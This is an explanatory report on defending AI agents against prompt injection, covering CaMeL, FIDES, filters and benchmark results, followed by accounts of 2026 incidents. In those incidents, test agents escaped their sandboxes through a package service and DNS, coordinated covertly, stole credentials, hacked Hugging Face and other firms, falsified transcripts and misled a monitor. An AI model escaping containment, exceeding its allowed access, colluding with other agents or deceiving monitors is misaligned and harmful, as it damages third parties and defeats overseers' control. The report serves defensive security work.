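Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's condition into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

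The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule addresses sabotage as well as theft. If an agent needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check must approve its actions.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant that manages a user's inbox.

| Property the assistant gives up | How it then works |
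|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only emails from trusted senders, such as close friends |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the user's real mail |
| Acting or communicating freely | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

Only the last row is much use for an office, because a company can't ignore every new customer and an assistant can't manage real mail without access to it. Under the rule, a designer has to restrict the assistant in some way. Here that again means having a person approve messages, and Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning without thinking.

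An agent may also change its properties during a session if it does so safely. For example, it could research a topic on the open web and then permanently switch off outside communication before it opens internal files. Any hidden instructions it picked up there would still be in its memory, but it could not send the files out.

Even then, an attacker could make the assistant give its user a false answer. Meta says the rule isn't meant to prevent such lesser harms.

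### Making the plan before reading the email

The Rule of Two treats the whole agent as compromised once it has read something untrusted. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, then blocks actions that would send the data where its label forbids. An agent can then read a stranger's email and still act, as long as the email doesn't determine anything it isn't allowed to.

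*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposed CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind for AI agents. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 idea of splitting the work between two language models. The planning model can call tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a reading model that has no tools.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) goes through the steps. Suppose a user has an email open and types, "Send the report to the address in this email."

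1. The planning model receives this sentence and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program fetches the email, asks the reading model for the address, finds the report and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted.
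3. The reading model looks for the address. It must return something in the form of an email address and can't return a paragraph of instructions.
4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email, which makes it untrusted too. The report has its own label, which can record who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for outgoing email. If the policy trusts the address, the report goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user for approval.

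The table shows how this works with different emails, under a policy that asks the user about every unfamiliar address.

| What the email contains | What the reading model returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The address of a colleague whom the policy trusts | That address | CaMeL sends the report |
| The address of a new client | That address | CaMeL asks the user |
| A hidden order to forward the whole mailbox | Some address, right or wrong | Nothing forwards the mailbox, because the program has no such step |
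| A hidden order to return the attacker's address | The attacker's address | CaMeL asks the user |

The hidden order to forward the mailbox fails even if the reading model treats it as a genuine instruction, because untrusted text can't add steps to the program. It can still influence which branch the program takes, for example when the plan is to create a meeting if the email requests one.

Willison's original design had no defence against the swapped address. The reading model would have returned the attacker's address, and the report would have gone there without any change to the plan. CaMeL's labels and policy check partly close this gap. The labels show that an address came from an email but not whether it is the right one, so CaMeL treats a new client's address and an attacker's the same way, and the user has to notice the difference.

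The separation can also help limit copies of private data. Reading is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the planning model would then see the user's request but not the emails.

### What labels can't catch

CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and the data that goes into them, but it doesn't ensure that the reading model's answers are true. If a user asks for a summary of ten emails, an instruction in one of them can still make the reading model leave something out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) warns that the summary might even pass a hidden instruction on to the user, who might act on it.

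Lampson's covert channels also remain. Tallam and Miller describe a program that contacts a website once for every unit of a secret number. No request contains the secret, but whoever counts the requests can learn it. An interpreter can cap the number of repetitions or combine them into one request.

Another gap appears when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch data about job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL, without additional security policies. An instruction planted in the database didn't affect the plans of the coordinator or the fetching agent. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the sending agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The sending agent's planning model therefore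 read the planted instruction, and the agent also emailed the data to an outsider.

Every agent had followed its own rules, but the data lost its label when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, with the labels attached. In their test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. This failure seems rare in their test, but a company that relies on a guarantee needs to know about it.

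### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The test plants hostile instructions in the data the agent has to read, and measures how often the agent finishes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

Early accounts of CaMeL's task performance were encouraging. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described it as comparable to that of other agents, and Tallam and Miller gave its completion rate as 67 percent in mid-2025. *Kairos* (2026), *SecureClaw* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found much lower rates when CaMeL enforced its policies.

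| Test | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* | 0.4% | 40.4% | With no defence, 28.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.0% of tasks |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | SecureClaw's own design completed 59 of 97 (61%) |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | Not compared here | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | The paper's own design completed roughly twice as many |

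*Kairos* gives the clearest comparison because it reports results for the same agent with and without the CaMeL defence. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but also kept the agent from doing more than half of its work.

Each of the three papers proposes a rival to CaMeL, so their researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL well. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the whole loss, though. *The LLMbda Calculus* cites TypeGuard, a separate system with similar policies. On the 21 Slack tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 without its policies and 8 with them, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers concluded that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

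That is plausible, because a user can easily ask an agent to do whatever a web page says, even though an attacker may have written the page. A secure agent should refuse the request or ask the user, and AgentDojo counts a refusal as a failure. The test result therefore depends on both how clumsy the defence is and how many of the tasks were unsafe to begin with.

Better models should reduce the clumsiness. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the drawbacks of their extended version generally shrank as models became more capable, and were modest for the strongest ones.

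### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design developed at Microsoft. CaMeL writes its whole plan in advance, whereas FIDES plans one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a placeholder name and shows the planning model only the name. The model can pass the placeholder to other tools without reading the text behind it.

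FIDES combines labels by simple rules. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. For trust, FIDES counts everyone who could have written to either document, because any of them could have influenced the summary. An agent may send data to a group only if everyone in the group may read it. It may take an important action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.

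Sometimes the planning model has to learn something from untrusted text to decide what to do next. FIDES can then have a separate model answer a fixed question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, with only yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into one bit. (Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.)

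With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 planted attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded without its policy checks and none with them. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent that had to obey the same policies. Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84 percent of tasks, the basic agent with policies 42 percent and FIDES 50 percent, so FIDES made up for only a minority of the tasks lost to the policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent doubled to 16 points.

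The security result also depends on the labels. AgentDojo has none, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. They did this to get a clear baseline, but it means they chose the labels for FIDES knowing where attacks could come from. A company has to decide which data to trust before it has seen the attacks, and an attacker can use any source that the company wrongly trusts.

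### Filters that look for injected text

A filter is much easier to install. It checks each email or web page before the agent reads it and blocks or removes anything that looks like an injected instruction. The agent can otherwise work as before.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with several other defences, including two filters: a small classifier based on the language model DeBERTa, and PromptArmor, which uses a larger model to find and remove injected instructions. On a selection of existing test cases, no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the underlying model was recent enough to resist them, but newly generated cases were harder.

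| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | Not compared here |
| DeBERTa filter | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |

PromptArmor seems to offer the best tradeoff, since it stopped more than half of the attacks and still let the assistant do most of its work. But all the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test of about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let through one attack and each filter let through three, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

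A filter's success rate also means less when the attacker can try again. Willison argues that catching 95 percent of attacks would be a failing grade in web security. If a filter misses one hostile message in 100, independently each time, an attacker who sends 300 different ones has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. CaMeL enforces its policies without having to recognise the attack, so new wording alone won't get past them. An attacker needs a mistake in the policies, a mistaken approval or a goal that the policies don't forbid.

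Filters do badly when outside text contains instructions that the agent ought to follow, such as a checkout page that tells customers to log in first. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) put at least one such instruction into each of 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, so often failed to distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones that agents using them completed almost none of the tasks.

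CaMeL's performance also dropped sharply on these tasks, but for a different reason. It settles its plan before it reads anything, and every task required the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. Li and colleagues count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, so they think AgentDojo overstates the performance of defences that stick to an initial plan. Their own test, *AgentDyn*, goes to the other extreme, since much office work, such as sending a known file to a known colleague, needs no change of plan. CaMeL should do better on that work than it did on *AgentDyn*.

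A company can use both. A filter can reduce the number of attacks that reach the agent, while labels and policies limit what the rest can do. But the company shouldn't rely on the filter to make an unsafe combination of permissions safe.

### Who writes the policies and approves the exceptions

Somebody has to decide which addresses an assistant may write to, which files may leave the company and which sources it should trust. In CaMeL, each tool has its own policy, written in code. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicate and contradictory rules that nobody reviews as a whole. They recommend a central set of rules that tools can reuse, such as a rule that allows sharing only within the company. Even Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies and is nervous about asking ordinary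 users to do it.

Running two models also takes time. Tallam and Miller estimated in 2025 that reading ten emails separately could add more than ten seconds, which is too slow for a live chat. Processing the emails together would reduce the delay.

The hardest drawback to reduce is the demand on the user's attention. When a policy blocks a legitimate task, the assistant has to give up or ask the user for approval. Suppose it asks an employee 20 times a day, and one request a year results from an attack. Over 250 working days, the employee would see about 5,000 requests, all but one of them legitimate. People who get that many legitimate requests tend to stop reading them. Willison points out that this can happen to experts, and cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged.

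Tallam and Miller suggest asking the user for approval only when the stakes justify it. An assistant could read a calendar without approval, ask for quick confirmation before moving a file to a shared folder, and require stronger approval before sending an email or transferring money. This would reduce the number of requests, but sending email, which would still need approval, is one of the main things people want an office assistant to do.

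Some developers are moving away from constantly asking users for approval. In 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default for several types of subscription to Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode the software approves or blocks most actions itself, so the user sees fewer requests. But the software can make mistakes too, and an attacker can keep trying until it does.

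## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The agents had left their sandboxes to look for ways to cheat. Unlike prompt injection, which requires an outsider who wants the data, this breach happened without any outsider telling the agents to break in.

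Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day for METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. This was far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so OpenAI's report is the main source on that.

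### The test and the intended isolation

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known weakness and must break in. It proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block such work for customers. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size that it had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The research model carried out most of the actions that followed.

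Each agent worked in its own container, a type of sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no permitted way to contact the other agents. Because programming often requires software packages, the containers could reach Artifactory, a package service made by the company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory fetched packages from public sites so that the agents didn't have to contact those sites themselves.

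Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. OpenAI found that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could not pass a task honestly kept working and searched their surroundings for another way to pass.

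### How the breach unfolded

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training first reach the internet through the package service, and an internal team notices some of this around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious scanning, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' traffic crashes the package service, and OpenAI finds that they control it and rebuilds it |
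| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers and later run their own commands there |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
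| 13 July | Agents copy private source code before the intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, about nine a minute.

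### What the agents took, and why

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem connected to cybersecurity tests, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. They also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

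The company's first disclosure mentioned only some internal datasets and several credentials. Later accounts list more, probably because the company was still investigating when it made that disclosure. The dates differ because Hugging Face counts about 17,600 actions from 9 July, including those on an outside server that the agents used as a base, while OpenAI dates the breach of Hugging Face itself to 11 to 13 July.

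The accounts disagree more seriously about the motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents came to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that marks the test. The agents had worked out how to produce correct flags within hours of starting the message board, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained illegitimately. In their view, the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to get past this check, which OpenAI had apparently not built.

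Wijk and colleagues have better evidence of the agents' motive because they could read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from recorded actions. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined shows agents joining the attack after recognising that it was outside their task.

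### What each allowlist entry can reach

The agents' containers could contact only approved services, but one of these had internet access of its own:

agent's sandbox → package service → public internet

OpenAI restricted the first connection and relied on the package service to use the second one properly. Flaws in the service let agents send requests through it to other addresses. Agents with permission to use the service could therefore reach everything it could reach.

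Anyone who writes an allowlist should therefore check what each entry can contact. The table does this for four hypothetical versions of a package service, assuming the worst case, in which an agent has taken over the service.

| Entry on the allowlist | What the service can contact | What the agent can then reach |
|---|---|---|
| A service that fetches packages on request | Any internet address | Any internet address |
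| The same service behind a firewall that permits two package sites | Two package sites | Those two sites |
| A store that staff fill from a checked drive | Nothing | The packages in the store |
| A store that also has a login to the company's cloud account | The cloud account | Whatever that login can open |

Someone who checks only the agent's own connections can't tell the four versions apart. In the second version, the firewall has to be separate from the package service, because an agent that controls the service could change its settings. The check also has to continue past the first service, because the agent may get further through the two package sites if they can fetch pages on request.

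### Isolating agents from one another

The package service also let the agents communicate with each other. It kept copies of what they fetched and, as Wijk and colleagues explain, did not hide one user's activity from another. Agents noticed that others were at work and began leaving notes, using the service as what Lampson called a storage channel. They could use the main message board with only the permissions for installing packages.

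When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, it removed the shared credential that agents had used to write files there. But the agents still shared the service, and two days later they were putting messages in folder names instead.

Communication let the group do things that a single agent could not. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to learn something useful to the rest. Once an agent had posted a stolen credential, hundreds of others could use it.

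Parisel's method for mapping agents' permissions starts from pairs in which one agent can write something that another reads. If 1,200 agents share one store, they form about 1.4 million such pairs, counting each direction separately. Reviewing one sandbox at a time would find none of them.

The notes also outlasted the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator control. To isolate agents properly, a developer would have to give each one a separate package store that it can't write to, and delete everything else when its run ends. Packages are the same for every agent, so this should require little more than storage and some setup time.

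### Why the alarm came after the breach

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the attack by the week of 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI reported stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI thus discovered its part in the breach while trying to warn the victim, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

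Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had received several earlier signals but missed some and failed to act on others. An internal team saw the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp its significance in early July. The responders who investigated the June alert correctly traced it to agents using the package service to communicate and get around the network, but advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.

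IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) is right to emphasise the response, because in June people at OpenAI understood an alert and let the agents carry on. Monitoring also failed in July. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, but the alert that led to them being stopped came more than 11 days later and concerned their activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face.

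The agents also moved fast, going from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, over a weekend. On 19 July, responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert.

When Hugging Face began to investigate, it tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of hostile commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and Hugging Face didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

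### Repairs

OpenAI removed the package service from its research containers on 20 July. Under its new rules, high-risk tests may use only a service that provides stored copies of web content, and other work needs case-by-case approval to fetch live pages. OpenAI is adding separate network controls around each sandbox and around the whole group of machines, so an agent has to get past both. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from opening new connections or changing its own limits.

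New alerts flag intrusion attempts, data leaving the network and unusual volumes of traffic. OpenAI is also adding decoys, which no legitimate program has a reason to touch. Like upload limits, volume alerts work better against the theft of weights than of passwords, which are much smaller. The largest test file that agents copied from Hugging Face was 731 MB, which would take about a minute to transfer on a connection that carries 1 TB a day.

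SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials. In July, OpenAI's agents took a key to Hugging Face's private network and used it almost 27 hours later. A key valid for a day would have expired by then, although the agents might have taken its replacement if they still controlled the server. Short lifetimes also don't help if an attacker steals the key that signs new credentials. The agents stole such a key from the package service on 13 July and could still use it six days later.

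OpenAI now uses software to monitor the agents' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it tested this on a case whose outcome it already knew. The June alert shows that notifying a person isn't enough, so the rule to pause when in doubt is probably the more important change.

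Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, but OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors end up seeing.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

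### Training pauses and the DNS lapse

OpenAI stopped the test before it shut down the models. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family and had locked away the weights. On 25 July it also stopped all training of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found another checkpoint still in use.

In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. The Rundown AI reports that the pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release, while the company strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Pauses also slow research. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, its agents produce more than three days of research output for every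 day its human researchers work.

Later in September, an agent got out again. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writes that OpenAI caught it using DNS to access an outside chatbot. DNS looks up the network address behind a name such as example.org. Most programs need it, so network operators usually allow it even where they block other traffic. But DNS is another permitted service with connections of its own, because a lookup can travel to a server outside the network and bring back an answer. The agent got past a filter that OpenAI had in place to prevent this misuse.

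OpenAI announced the lapse in the week before Green's essay of 30 September and paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model. The lapse did far less known damage than the July breach, but OpenAI announced it only about a month after publishing its plan to close indirect routes to the internet. OpenAI, like Lampson, evidently had no sure way to find every channel out of a system.

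### Whether better sandboxes are enough

Some security specialists see the breach mainly as careless engineering. The SANS Internet Storm Center says the attacker's speed and independence were new but its methods were not. The remedies are therefore familiar, such as isolation and least privilege. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. He adds that Anthropic and Google have also had incidents. Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under US computer crime law.

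Ordinary good practice might have prevented the July breach. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential, left a known flaw unfixed, and restarted its tests the day after repairing a service that agents had taken over.

Patching the package service might not prevent another breach, because the agents repeatedly found flaws that its maker, JFrog, didn't know about and so hadn't fixed. JFrog's release notes list eight separate vulnerabilities, according to Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The sandbox software can also fail. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), Schneier quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

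RAND recommends more independent layers of defence against attackers who exploit unknown flaws, and one episode in July supports this. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. It then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got out only through the package service, the one route with no second barrier behind it.

OpenAI argues that the models' conduct has to change too. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company considers the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models also didn't act as their developer intended. OpenAI has an interest in not blaming the breach on its security alone, but its report gives evidence for this view. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied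 it, and the training system rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. It also thinks that training agents to cooperate through an official tool taught them to look for unofficial ways to cooperate.

In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This change involves no new training. However, a hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that joined the attack would still leave seven, and a single agent started the main message board. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

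In a passage quoted by Willison, Green points out that the notes in the package service changed what other agents did even though each agent had its own sandbox, so stronger sandboxes alone can't solve this problem. He compares it to a worm, a program that spreads by making each infected computer infect others. Personal assistants that exchange emails and share documents could spread instructions the same way. A developer can take away a test agent's shared package store, but an office assistant has to read messages from other people's assistants to do its job. It needs information-flow controls like CaMeL's, or a model that reliably refuses instructions that spread this way.

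In tests like ExploitGym, a developer can tell the model to stay within bounds, but has to remove the filters that block hacking to measure how well the model can hack. The sandbox then has to contain the model even if it ignores its instructions.

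## Test environments that were open to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package service before they could reach Hugging Face. In tests by other developers, agents reached the internet without defeating any barrier, from environments the developers had assumed were isolated. Anthropic discovered such cases in July 2026, and Meta and Google later confirmed their own.

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, built the environments for all these tests. It worked with Anthropic on the 2025 design for confidential inference under its former name, Pattern Labs. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular also ran the environment in an incident that OpenAI reported on 4 August, separate from the Hugging Face breach.

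### Three breaches that nobody had noticed

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. It found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

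In each run, Claude had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a flag, much as in ExploitGym. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about the connection.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. The objection seems fair, since Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had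 generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### A fourth breach that the search missed

In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed another breach, from January 2026. It had discovered the breach in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic's July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a whole set of transcripts from tests with internet access.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

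| Model | How it reached the internet | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Through a route that led out of the exercise's other machines | Took control of an outsider's system and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Directly from its own container | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | With credentials it found in the exercise | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
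| Internal research model | Through the target machines | Broke into one company's systems |

The Opus 4.6 agent accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task had become impossible and used a command to abort. The command failed because of a separate configuration error, this time in Anthropic's software. The agent tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other ways to get the flag.

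### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its Muse Spark models had hacked another company during a test. A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). According to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", which EDRM identifies as the one Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

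Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. It remains unclear how long the breach went unnoticed and who found it.

Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, during a test that was also run by Irregular, according to a news report that Willison quotes. The confirmation came months after the hacks, but it is unclear when Google itself found out.

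### Controls that fail and controls that were never on

OpenAI's agents got past a control that was working. In these cases, the control was never in force and existed only in the prompt. Strengthening a control helps when an attacker has defeated it, but not when nobody put it in force.

The second kind of failure requires much less skill from the AI. Anthropic says that Claude used an open path and then basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. This kind of failure is also harder to notice. OpenAI's agents crashed the package service while misusing it, which led staff to investigate. When a connection is open, no rule blocks the traffic, so the logs contain no blocked attempts.

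A long record of harmless runs doesn't prove that a control is on, because an agent that solves its task in the intended way has no reason to try an outside connection. Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs because it believed Claude could have obtained internet access in them, yet only six ended in a known breach.

In SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests from March 2026, agents could escape from sandboxes with known misconfigurations but not from the hardest scenarios. That result is now out of date, because OpenAI's agents later exploited flaws that the package service's maker didn't know about. Developers now have to check that their barriers are on and assume that a capable agent may still get through one.

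### Testing the isolation from inside

The most direct check is to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before the agent starts. A short program can try several outside domain names and IP addresses, and the run should go ahead only if every attempt fails. Reading the configuration file is a weaker check because another setting may override it.

A failed connection can also mean that the test program is broken, so the program should also try a connection that should work, such as one to the service that runs the model. If that connection works and all the others fail, the result is much more convincing.

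Anthropic's four incidents show that testing for internet access only from the agent's own container isn't enough. Such a test would have revealed the connection that Opus 4.7 used, but probably not the others. The research model got out through the machines it was supposed to break into, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise. The tester also has to try every machine the agent might take over and every credential it might find, just as someone writing an allowlist has to check what each permitted service can reach.

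The test should also continue during the run, because environments change. The research model's target was set to run for only 24 hours, and it shut down while the agent was still working. The agent went looking for it and ended up on the internet. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a check made at the start to go out of date.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. To find barriers an agent could defeat, it also wants them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This exercise should come after the connection test, because asking a model to escape from an environment that is already open to the internet could cause the kind of incident the exercise is meant to prevent.

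### Blocking by default and stopping automatically

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for allowlists also applies to test environments. If an environment allows outgoing traffic by default, a forgotten setting leaves it open while the test appears to work normally. Blocking all traffic by default is therefore safer.

Anthropic's rules for partners allow outside connections only to the model's own API, and the keys for it must stay outside the sandbox. The company had already set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April. It says this work failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

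Automatic shutdown limits the damage if the block is missing. In the Mythos 5 run, the agent reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the malicious package more than 1,300 actions later. It spent most of that time trying to register an email address and find a phone number. A rule that ended the run at the first successful outside connection would have prevented the attack. There was less time to stop the agent in the Opus 4.7 run, because it began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company.

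The shutdown should depend on network traffic, because the agent's own explanation can mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because the agent's reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

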